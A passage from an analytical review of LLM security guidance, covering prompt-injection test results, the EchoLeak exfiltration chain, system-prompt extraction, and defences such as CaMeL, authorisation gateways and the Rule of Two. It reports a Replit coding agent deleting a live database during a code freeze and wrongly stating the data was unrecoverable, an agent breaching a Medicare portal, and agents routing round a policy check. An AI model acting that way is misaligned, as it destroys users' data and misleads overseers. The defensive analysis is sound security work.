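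Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They give as their reason that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know much less, but the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, while 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A skilled attacker's rate could be well above that average. The organisers also had vendors switch off their additional filters, so the figures describe the models and not complete products.

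Anthropic, whose model performed best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism among the attackers unlikely. They also found no clear link between a model's rate and the number of people who attacked it.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and resistance can change a lot between generations. When the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement may be specific to these attacks, because nobody wrote them to target Gemini 3 Pro. Buyers should therefore read any published rate as applying only to the model version and attackers tested.

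### Why a low rate can still mean a breach

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The best and worst rates in the competition give these results:

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 500 attempts |
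|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with eight attempts at 8.5%. An attacker can automate email, so 139 attempts might take an afternoon, unless the recipient notices and blocks the sender.

Independence means that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but the competition's data contradict this. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios (80%) should have been breached at least once, but only 13 were. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, although an uneven spread of attempts could account for part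 of the gap. The formula may therefore overstate the risk for a typical application, but it understates the risk for one that resembles the 13.

However, attackers also learn from failed attempts and can reuse attacks that succeed. Deep and colleagues recorded sudden breakthroughs after hundreds of failures from which the attacker had learned. Attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked at least half the time when the organisers repeated them on the same model. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

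The success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. In Nasr and colleagues' human competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded against the same model with the PromptGuard detector. The rate probably rose because different people tried the two challenges, or because participants had more practice by the second, rather than because the detector weakened the model. Comparing percentages from open competitions can therefore mislead readers about whether a defence helps.

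A more useful measure for developers is how much effort it takes to find one attack that works on their actual application, and how long that attack keeps working. Participants in the same competition eventually beat every challenge, including one in which only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against a defended GPT-5 Mini.

### Output filters and output handling

Checks on the model's output run after an attack has already worked on the model, so they don't rely on the model to resist it. An output filter blocks replies that contain forbidden content, such as a password. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, a simple filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks. The paper reports 15,000 attacks, but it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which add up to 30,000.

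The researchers measured leaks by searching each reply for the exact secrets, the bot's name and long phrases from the system prompt, and the filter searched for much the same text. A reply that revealed a secret in altered form could therefore have passed the filter and also counted as no leak. The experiment shows that a text search reliably catches exact wording, which is useful for protecting a password, but it provides little evidence about how well the filter would stop determined attackers.

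The same study's summary plays down a more surprising result. When the researchers removed the output filter and combined all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. A single complete secret scores 0.30, so no complete secret leaked. Each of these defences had failed on its own within 2,770 attacks. In this one campaign, the combined defences protected the secrets for longer than any one of them did, although the paper states that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke.

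A filter of this kind can detect only what has been specified in advance, such as the company's database password. It can't detect that the account number on a plumber's invoice is wrong, because the number itself is harmless.

Output handling is the wider problem of what other software does with the model's text. According to Respan, mistakes here can let an attacker run code in a user's browser or on the company's servers. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, gives unusually concrete advice. It tells developers to check that output has the expected format and to convert special characters so that a web page displays them as text. Developers should also never pass output directly to a program that executes commands, and should use parameterised queries for databases.

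This advice is ordinary software security, and it passes the tests that most advice on injection fails. A reviewer can put a harmless command into a test copy of the application's output and see whether anything runs. The result doesn't depend on which model the developer uses, the attacker's skill or the number of attempts.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is useful for comparing these kinds of advice because the attack had to get past several of the recommended defenses in turn. An outsider sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. The victim didn't have to click on anything in it but, as Kumar and colleagues point out, did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Copilot then followed the instructions and put private data in the address of an image. The program displaying the answer fetched the image automatically,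 which sent the data to the attacker.

| Link in the chain | Advice that applies | Would the advice have broken the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves an outsider's email | Label outside content and screen it for injections | Not reliably. Microsoft had a detector, and the email got past it |
| The model follows the email's instructions | Give firm system instructions and choose a resistant model | Sometimes, and an attacker could send another email |
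| The model adds private data to its answer | Limit what the model can reach while it handles outside content | Yes, if the limit kept the email and the private data apart |
| The display program fetches the image | Don't let output trigger automatic requests to outside addresses | Yes, if the rule had no exceptions |

The condition in the last row matters because Microsoft did restrict the sites from which Copilot's answers could load images, but the published attack sent its request through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the permitted list. An auditor working from a checklist item such as "validate outputs" would have passed the system. To rule out the attack, the item would have needed to require that the model's output cannot cause a request, by any route, to an address the model generated.

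OWASP's 2026 list comes closer to this. According to Invicti, the entry on improper output handling now explicitly mentions that data can escape through programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's answer. OWASP added this more than a year after EchoLeak became public, and in the same edition moved the entry from fifth place to last. Invicti says the entry fell because those above it had become more urgent.

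The list's order may be a fair ranking of risks, but it is a poor guide to what to fix first. In EchoLeak, prompt injection started the attack and output handling let the data out. Prompt injection has no complete remedy, but a developer can often deal with the output handling problem in a few days by switching off automatic image loading. Someone who works down the list from the top would spend months on the hardest item before reaching one of the easiest. An item's exact position matters little as long as readers know that the numbers measure concern, not how hard a fix is or how well it works.

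EchoLeak has no known victims, so it shows only that such an attack chain could work on a widely used product with several defences.

### Hidden context

OWASP's 2026 entry on hidden context covers internal policies and retrieved documents as well as the system prompt. Its advice, quoted by Invicti, is to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

The tests support that assumption. Deep and colleagues also attacked three models with their standard safety settings on and no other defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed their entire hidden prompts, including all three secrets, within ten rounds. Extracting the secrets from Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300 rounds. In 2023, users also extracted the system prompts of two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat (along with its code name, "Sydney") and Snapchat's My AI.

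Those two leaks were mainly embarrassing. OWASP rates this risk from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and what an attacker can do with it. Suppose the letting agency's system prompt told the assistant to approve invoices under £500 without asking anyone. That sentence contains no password, but a fraudster who extracts it knows to send invoices for £495. Removing it from the prompt wouldn't help much if the rule still applied, since a fraudster could find the limit by trial and error. The agency would need a control that works even when everyone knows about it, such as the check against approved bank accounts.

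Although OWASP's advice begins with an assumption, it is easy to check. A reviewer can collect everything the application sends to the model, search it for credentials, and consider what would happen if a customer read each remaining rule. Filters against leaks then provide secondary protection for information the company would merely prefer to keep private. The experiment by Deep and colleagues supports this advice, because its attacker would have had no secrets to steal if the application had kept them in separate code.

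### Managing injection, and the case for filters

Several of the organisations that know prompt injection best have stopped promising to eliminate it. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact. Writing about its browser agent the same month, OpenAI said that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams and social engineering. Google has described Gemini's protection as layers that make attacks more difficult and expensive. OWASP's 2026 list, as quoted by Invicti, advises developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

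The test results support these positions, and so do researchers with no model to sell. The positions also suit companies that sell models, since customers are less likely to blame a vendor for a problem considered unsolvable. Models are still not equally exposed, and the 17-fold difference between the best and the worst in the competition is a good reason to choose one carefully.

The remaining disagreement is about how useful filters and detectors are. Nasr and colleagues broke every one they tried, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the attempts that researchers find in the field are unsophisticated. Khodayari and colleagues traced nearly all the planted instructions in their web collection to a few dozen templates, which a filter could learn to recognise. A defence can be worth using even if the best attackers can get past it.

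This argument is weakest in assuming that detectors stop crude attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's fixed template, which is public and well known, succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. On Llama 3.3 70B, PromptGuard made no difference. Only PIGuard stopped the template almost completely on both models, but it also cut the agent's useful work by nearly half. It is therefore worth measuring whether a filter catches crude injections before buying it. A company can do this in a day by running the filter on a few hundred known injections and a month of its own harmless emails.

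The other limit is that crude attacks seldom work. Suppose a payment assistant receives 1,000 of them a year and 1% succeed. A filter that stops nine out of ten would reduce the successful attacks from ten to one, which is well worth having if each costs £840. The same filter would do very little to stop one fraudster who gets a copy of it, rewrites an invoice until it passes, and asks for £84,000.

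## Advice on limiting what a deceived or mistaken agent can do

A cap on payments would stop the £84,000 transfer however the fraudster worded the invoice, because the payment software applies the cap after the model has made its mistake. OWASP built its 2026 list around this kind of protection. It tells developers to give up trying to build a model that nobody can fool and, in a passage that Invicti quotes, to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model.

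According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders write that this approach runs through all ten entries and that they can now back it with evidence. The claim about evidence overstates what incident data can show, because the records rarely show what happened when a limit held.

The change is also less abrupt than some readers think. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still offered some hope that a model could resist being fooled. But that edition's entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* already contains most of the measures that OWASP now promotes, so a developer who had followed it closely would have little to change.

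### The measures

OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that allows damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. It gives three root causes. The first is excessive functionality, where an application's tools can do things the job doesn't require, such as a tool for reading documents that can also delete them. The second is excessive permissions, where the tools have more access to other systems than they need. The third is excessive autonomy, where the application takes high-impact actions without independent confirmation.

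The main measures are much easier to check than advice on resisting injection:

| Measure | Example | How a reviewer could check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, narrower tools | A mail tool that reads but cannot send or delete | List every function the model can call | Harm through the remaining tools |
| Least privilege | A database account that can only read the product table | Use that account to try to delete a row in a test copy | Misuse of access the job does need |
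| Acting with the user's own rights | A code assistant that signs in as the user | Ask, as one user, for another user's file | Theft of the user's own data |
| Sandboxing | A coding agent confined to listed folders and websites | Try to open an unlisted site | Leaks through a listed site |
| Human approval | The user presses "send" on each draft | Try to send without the click | The user doesn't notice the problem |
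| Authorisation outside the model | Payment software that refuses unknown accounts | Submit a payment to an unknown account | A harmful request that the rules allow |

All of these except sandboxing appear in the 2025 entry. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 advice on sandboxes appears under unbounded consumption, which is a strange place to look for a way to contain an agent.

OWASP repeatedly tells developers to limit tools and permissions to "the minimum necessary", but this wording leaves open what counts as necessary. Two reviewers would agree on whether an account can delete records, but could disagree on whether the job requires it. A developer can settle most such disagreements by listing the actions the job requires before choosing any tools, so that reviewers can compare the account's permissions with the list.

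An assistant that acts with the user's own rights can open only the files that the user could open anyway. If it instead connects to a document store through an account that can open everybody's files, one employee could ask it for another's salary letter. Limiting the assistant to the user's rights doesn't protect the files that the user can open from an injected instruction, which runs with the same rights. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, put at risk data that the victim was entitled to read.

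OWASP's Steve Wilson recommends similar measures. Constantin (2026) summarises them in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* as read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson also works for a security company. Google's guidance for app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* (Android Developers), also recommends minimal permissions, narrow tools and human approval.

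OWASP separates these measures from logging and rate limits, which reduce damage but don't prevent it. For example, a limit of ten outgoing emails an hour gives staff time to notice that an assistant is leaking files if somebody reads the log, but the first email could still contain the most valuable file.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Limiting each tool separately can leave dangers that come from combining tools. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch private data and send it out. Leung and colleagues, who study which AI risks companies can insure, treat the trifecta as a design flaw that requires controls before insurance coverage.

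HackerDNA (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, reports that OWASP now cites the trifecta as a check to make before deployment. It is a good checklist item because a reviewer can check it from a diagram of the application, without attacking anything. HackerDNA, which sells security training, adds that removing any one of the three parts closes the high-impact route. That is true for data theft but not for every attack. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete a database if its tools allow it.

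Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third part to cover this. It advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval.

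Willison welcomed the rule but disagreed that any two properties are safe together. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data, for example by posting abuse from a company's public account. The rule is more useful for spotting the worst designs than for certifying that the others are safe.

The letting agency's payment assistant has all three properties. It reads invoices from outside, has access to the agency's payment system and prepares transfers. It couldn't do its job without all three, so the Rule of Two requires human approval, which had already failed to stop the £840 payment.

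### How much human approval adds

Approval works only if people refuse the requests they should. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users click without reading, though some surely do.

Users can accept 93% of an agent's permission requests whether or not they read them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which would cause harm, and users refuse 70. If they refuse at random, they will let through more than four of the five harmful requests on average, but if they read carefully, they could refuse all five.

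The most important measure of an approval step is the share of harmful requests that users refuse. A company could measure this by adding a few test requests that are plainly wrong but do nothing if approved, as many firms already do with fake phishing emails. It could then compare approval screens, such as one that shows the account number and one that doesn't. Reporting the refusal rate on a checklist would be far more informative than confirming that an approval button exists.

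Reducing the number of permission prompts is likely to help too. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent could work freely inside set boundaries. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would become 160. If each careful decision takes ten seconds, reviewing them all would take under half an hour instead of nearly three hours, and a person might be willing to do that.

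Anthropic has also tried replacing many of the approval clicks with a classifier that blocks risky actions. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. This may still be better than a tired user, but nobody has published a comparison. The classifier is also a model that can make mistakes, so it doesn't limit an agent as firmly as a read-only account does.

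The Agent Incident Registry, by Kumar and colleagues, can't show whether requiring user approval works. Its main group includes only two cases from the field in which a user had to approve the agent's action. Both involved harm, but a harmful request that a user refused would almost never reach the registry.

The registry's labels add another difficulty. Kumar and colleagues classify an agent by the authority it exercised in the event, regardless of what the product offers. If a user switches off approval and the agent then deletes something, they count the case under more autonomous agents rather than approval-gated ones. That describes the event sensibly, but it hides cases where people get tired of an approval control and turn it off, which is one of the most common ways such a control could fail.

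### Separating the plan from the reading

Some newer designs try not to rely on the model resisting an attack or the user noticing it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), describes six patterns that enforce the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

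In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never reads their results. In another, the agent fixes its list of steps before it reads anything from outside. A third uses two models, one that plans and calls tools and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The remaining patterns process each document separately, turn the plan into a program, or remove text from the model's input once it's no longer needed. The paper supports the patterns with reasoning and case studies rather than measured attack rates.

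*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops the two-model idea into a working system, CaMeL, and evaluates it. To see how CaMeL works, suppose Priya, a property manager, has an assistant that can read her inbox, open her files and send email. She asks it to send Tom the viewing times from Dana's latest message.

1. The planning model sees Priya's request but none of her email. It writes a short program that finds Dana's message, extracts the times, looks up Tom's address in Priya's contacts and sends the times to that address.
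2. A second model, which has no tools, reads Dana's message and returns the times.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, such as a rule that recipients must come from Priya or her contacts.

Suppose a fraudster has taken over Dana's account and hidden an instruction in the message to forward every tenancy contract to an outside address. The second model may well be fooled, but it can only return wrong text where the times should be. The program has no step that opens a contract, and the message cannot add one.

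Separation has a different effect on each thing that Priya might ask for:

| Priya's request | Result with separation |
|---|---|
| Summarise this morning's email | Works, but a planted instruction can distort the summary |
| Send Tom the viewing times from Dana's email | Works, and the email can't change the recipient or add a file |
| Send the contract to the address in Dana's email | Stops or asks Priya, because the address came from untrusted text |
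| Do whatever Dana's email asks | Doesn't work, because the steps would have to come from the email |

Requests like the last one make up much of a human assistant's work. A developer could let the planning model read the email and write a new plan, but then whoever wrote the email would be able to influence what the assistant does, which is the original problem.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. That is a difference of about seven of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL also used a little under three times as many tokens as ordinary tool use, so a business that spends £200 a month on an assistant's model calls might spend between £500 and £600 with CaMeL. That is cheap for an assistant that handles contracts, but perhaps not for one that sorts newsletters.

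The trade-off looks much better than PIGuard's in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, where the agent lost nearly half its useful work and most adaptive attacks still got through. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only rough.

CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues retested. Skill at persuading models helps an attacker less against CaMeL, because its interpreter doesn't treat the email as instructions. But someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. An attack will get through every time if a policy is too permissive, while an overly strict policy means repeated permission requests, which bring back the problem of users clicking without reading.

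### Checking each action outside the agent

A simpler approach is to leave the agent as it is and check each action before it happens. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Each user message carries a cryptographic signature. When the agent requests a tool, the gateway identifies the verified user behind the request and checks whether that user may use the tool that often and with those recipients, files or web addresses.

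Kodathala first tested 15 models without the gateway on eight attacks modelled on a published red-team study. Among the models that completed the full test, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on any model, and each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

The zero mainly confirms that the software applies its rules, since a fixed rule that forbids an action will block it whichever of the 15 models attempts it. It is harder to tell whether the rules would cover attacks that their author had not seen. The AgentDojo banking tasks are a slightly better test. There the gateway blocked all seven harmful tool calls that the agents made, while two injections succeeded against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. With only seven calls, a perfect score would be compatible with a true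 failure rate as high as 35%, even if the calls were a random sample of attacks.

The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment, to someone the user had never paid before. The same rule would have saved the letting agency £840, but it would also delay payment of a new plumber's first invoice until a member of staff added the account, ideally after calling a number that didn't come from the invoice. The 0.03-millisecond figure excludes the time staff would spend on this.

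The design in Kodathala stops a stranger from using the owner's authority by claiming to be the owner, but the paper is unusually clear about what the design can't do. If an injected instruction runs during the owner's own session, only limits such as those on recipients and amounts of use can stop it. A series of permitted actions can still add up to a harmful result, and an owner can order something destructive.

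Kodathala's tests with two existing agent programs produced the most useful finding for people who write checklists. When Kodathala left the programs' built-in tools for files, commands and web access switched on, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway. A company could therefore install a policy check, show it to an auditor and get no protection from it. Requiring proof that the agent cannot bypass the check would be more useful than requiring that a check exist. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had taken on an Agent Control Standard, meant to extend its guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running.

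### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a service for building software, deleted a live database. Kumar and colleagues report that it did so during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to make changes. Jason Lemkin, the software investor who was using the agent, reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to the agent's output, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin then restored it.

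Nobody had attacked the system. The code freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had a working connection to the database. Such an instruction is no more reliable than the system-prompt rules that fail in injection tests.

OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency was already available, and two of its measures applied. One is requiring approval for high-impact actions. OWASP's example of a failure is a tool that deletes a user's documents without confirmation, which is specific enough to cover a live database, since that matters at least as much. Kumar and colleagues note that the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one.

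The other measure, least privilege, was harder to apply. OWASP's example is an agent that only needs to read a product table, but a coding agent has to create, change and delete tables as part of its job. A developer can't tell from "the minimum necessary" which permissions to withhold. OWASP could improve the entry by adding an instruction to give the agent its own copy of the database and no credentials for the live one. Replit announced a separation of this kind after the incident. A reviewer could test the separation in a minute by trying to connect to the live database with the agent's credentials. The entry would also be better with a requirement for backups that the agent can't reach.

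### The Medicare portal breach

The second case is harder to match to the advice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

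At Replit, the agent damaged a system that its user had connected to it, whereas the Medicare portal's owner had no part in running the agent involved. Much of OWASP's entry is written for the first situation. OWASP advises developers to put authorisation in "downstream systems", which makes sense for a company's own database but not for a foreign government's website. The portal's operator needed ordinary web security, as it would against any intruder, and no checklist for LLM applications could have replaced that.

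The advice that did apply to the agent's side was OWASP's recommendation to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that fetches any web address. But an agent that does research or programming may need broad web access, and the OWASP entry doesn't explain how to restrict such an agent. A specific rule would list the sites the agent may interact with, allow it only to read from the rest, and cut it off if it tries to get past a login or an error page. The last part is difficult to enforce because a request that exploits a flaw can look much like one that reads a page. A list of permitted sites is cruder but far easier to test.

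The delay exposes another gap in OWASP's advice, which tells developers to log what their agents do and "respond accordingly" to undesirable actions but doesn't specify whom to tell or how soon. By contrast, since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn the authorities of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and 72 hours to send a fuller report, as Constantin explains. The act covers flaws in products and doesn't govern how somebody deploys an agent, but a checklist could set a similar deadline. If an agent entered a system without permission, its operator would have to tell the system's owner within 24 hours.

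### What failures without an attacker mean for the lists

Many security documents, including MITRE ATLAS, begin with an adversary, and teams often begin threat modelling by deciding who might attack them. A team that did this well for Replit's agent could have listed thieves, vandals and malicious packages without considering that a helpful agent might delete the database during an ordinary task. Rescorla (2026) makes the general point in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems can misbehave badly even without an adversary.

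OWASP's excessive agency entry handles this better than most, because it applies whatever caused the malfunction and names invented output as one of the triggers. Its only worked scenario is an attack, though, so a hurried reader may take the measures for defences against attackers. The controls differ a lot in whether they help with both problems:

| Control | Model deceived by planted text | Model mistaken, with no attacker |
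|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Stops some crude attempts | No effect |
| Planning before reading | Planted text can't add actions | Little effect if the plan itself is wrong |
| Checking who the user is | Strangers can't borrow authority | Little effect, because the request is genuine |
| Narrow tools and permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Human approval | Helps if the person notices | Helps if the person notices |
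| Backups the agent can't reach | Restores lost data but can't recall leaked data | Restores lost data |

CaMeL is built to keep untrusted data from steering the agent, but its planning model can still write a bad program from an honest request. The gateway's identity check would have confirmed only that Lemkin was the user. A company that buys one of these systems to stop injections still needs ordinary limits on what the agent can delete or spend.

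If a developer can implement only a few controls, the ones in both columns are the natural place to start. Their value also depends less on how common injection is. A read-only database account, for example, is worth having whether OWASP's voters or its incident data give the more accurate picture.

Tests also have to change. Kumar and colleagues suggest disturbing the workload, system state, permissions and recovery process without adding any hostile text. For a coding agent, this could mean a table that looks empty because a query failed, a permission that expires halfway through a job, or a backup that has stopped running. The tester gives the agent a normal task and watches what it does. These tests need no attacker or security expertise, so a developer can run them on every new version.

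### Whether restricting agents makes them less secure

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects to the whole direction of the advice. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that a system can find and repair its own faults only if it has enough freedom, and that cutting that freedom makes it less capable and less secure. Maccherone warns that most security teams, when told to contain the damage, will add another gate or approval step. Conventional software stays the same after a review, but an agent produces new behaviour on every run, which nobody can approve in advance. Maccherone would rather invest in noticing failures quickly, tracing their causes and letting the system adapt.

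Hayes gave the main reply in the same article, arguing that a model's permissions can be deterministic even if its behaviour is unpredictable. Its credentials should reach only what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. If an agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, its misuse becomes a minor logged incident rather than a breach. The argument is sound, though it also suits the business of Hayes's employer, which sells identity management products.

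Permissions work even when an agent behaves unpredictably, because nobody has to predict what it will do. If the agent's account has no right to delete tables, the database will refuse the command however the agent sends it. Because the rules are deterministic, a badly chosen one will fail consistently, and somebody has to review them when the agent's job changes.

Maccherone's point about repair is stronger. Suppose an agent discovers at three in the morning that a fault on the letting agency's website is exposing tenants' bank details. If it is only allowed to read the code and work on a test copy, it can find the fault and write and test a fix, but it can't install the fix, so the details stay exposed until somebody wakes up. Giving it full control of the live site would solve this but also recreate the conditions at Replit.

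The agency could give the agent one extra power, to take the affected page offline. This would do little harm if the agent were wrong, and anyone could reverse it in the morning. It would be consistent with both least privilege and what Maccherone calls agency "pointed at the right thing".

Actions that can't be reversed need limits, even when the agent gets fast feedback. An assistant that sorts tenants' emails badly can improve once somebody corrects it, and its first few mistakes do little harm. But if it sends £84,000 to a fraudster, the bank may not be able to get the money back, however good the feedback is.

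## Advice on suppliers, stored data and credentials

Limits on an agent work only if its tools do what they are supposed to do and nobody else has its credentials. In several of the best-documented attacks on AI applications, one of those conditions failed while the model behaved normally. The attackers used malicious packages, stolen credentials and badly configured systems, which were familiar problems long before LLM applications existed.

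### The postmark-mcp package

The Postmark service sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, so that AI assistants could send email through Postmark. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's server.

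The developer had no connection with Postmark, the company whose name the package used. Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm, and its services were unaffected. According to Koi, the developer copied the code from Postmark's public repository and added the malicious line.

Most advice about agents would not have prevented the theft. The model followed the user's request, so there was no prompt injection to detect. A person who approved every draft would not have caught the theft, because the package added the extra recipient afterwards. A policy check between the model and the tool would have covered only the recipients the user had chosen.

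The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork, and it also sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. The number of victims could be far below 300, because automated mirrors and security scanners also download new packages and one company may download a package many times, and none of these accounts names a victim.

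It is also doubtful that the attacker earned users' trust patiently, because the package apparently behaved well for only two days. The Hacker News dates the upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's national cyber response team, dates the malicious version 1.0.16 to 17 September. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a listing for one of the clean versions, points to a similar date. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns hostile, and Postmark describes an attacker who built trust over 15 versions, but the borrowed name probably did more to win users' trust than the package's record did.

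A developer could have avoided the package by checking Postmark's documentation, which lists the official tools. Waiting before installing new releases might also have helped. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the hostile version. A two-week waiting period would have been long enough, but a company that waited only one week would have installed the hostile version about two days before the entry appeared.

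Other people have used the same trick since. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* describes an npm package with a name similar to that of an official MCP server for databases. The package sent details of each computer that installed it to an outside address. The address contains the word "canary", which security researchers often use for harmless tests, so this may have been an experiment. Anyone who counts entries in databases like OSV as attacks should check whether some were tests.

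### LiteLLM and hostile agent skills

LiteLLM is a program that lets an application use models from several providers through one interface. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with it and several other projects. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), TeamPCP got in through compromised Python packages and malicious changes it submitted to the projects' code repositories. It then planted a program that stole credentials, such as cloud keys, from the systems developers use to build software. It made money from the credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

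The evidence of harm is stronger here than in the postmark-mcp case. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on "numerous" cases connected with the campaign, though Google gives no number. Kodathala cites a secondhand figure of about 47,000 downloads of the hostile LiteLLM builds in the three hours they were available. As with postmark-mcp, the download figure doesn't show how many victims there were.

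Waiting one day before installing new releases would have avoided those builds. The same rule would not have stopped postmark-mcp, so a checklist that recommends a delay should give a length and a reason for it. Longer delays also postpone security fixes, and they work only if somebody else installs the release sooner and notices the problem.

The group also targeted Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Supply chain advice regularly includes running such scanners, and a scanner often has access to the code and credentials of everything it checks. A company could therefore have been exposed through a tool it installed to follow the advice. Scanning is still worthwhile, but the scanner needs the same restrictions as any other supplier's software. For example, it could run without cloud keys or permission to publish releases.

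A hostile supplier can also attack an agent through "skills", packages of instructions and code that let it perform a new task. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, reported on hostile skills for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The skills looked like useful add-ons but contained hidden routines that ran unauthorised code. OpenClaw has extensive access to the user's computer, so a hostile skill could copy files or download more malware.

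OpenClaw has since arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill in its public marketplace. The scan looks for unsafe instructions as well as hostile code, and the marketplace then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this an essential layer of defence, but it gives no figures for how many hostile skills the scan catches or how many harmless ones it blocks. The group also has an interest in judging the scan favourably, since Google owns VirusTotal.

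### An open database and stolen keys

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, leaked 1.5 million API tokens in 2026, according to Deep and colleagues, including OpenAI keys that agents had shared in plain text. The security company Wiz found the problem, a database with no rules on which records a visitor could read.

Calling the tokens "leaked" is a little misleading, because Wiz showed that outsiders could read them, not that criminals had taken them. The total also exaggerates the number of people affected, since Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Most of the tokens let their holder impersonate an agent on Moltbook, whereas a stolen OpenAI key lets someone run up a bill for its owner.

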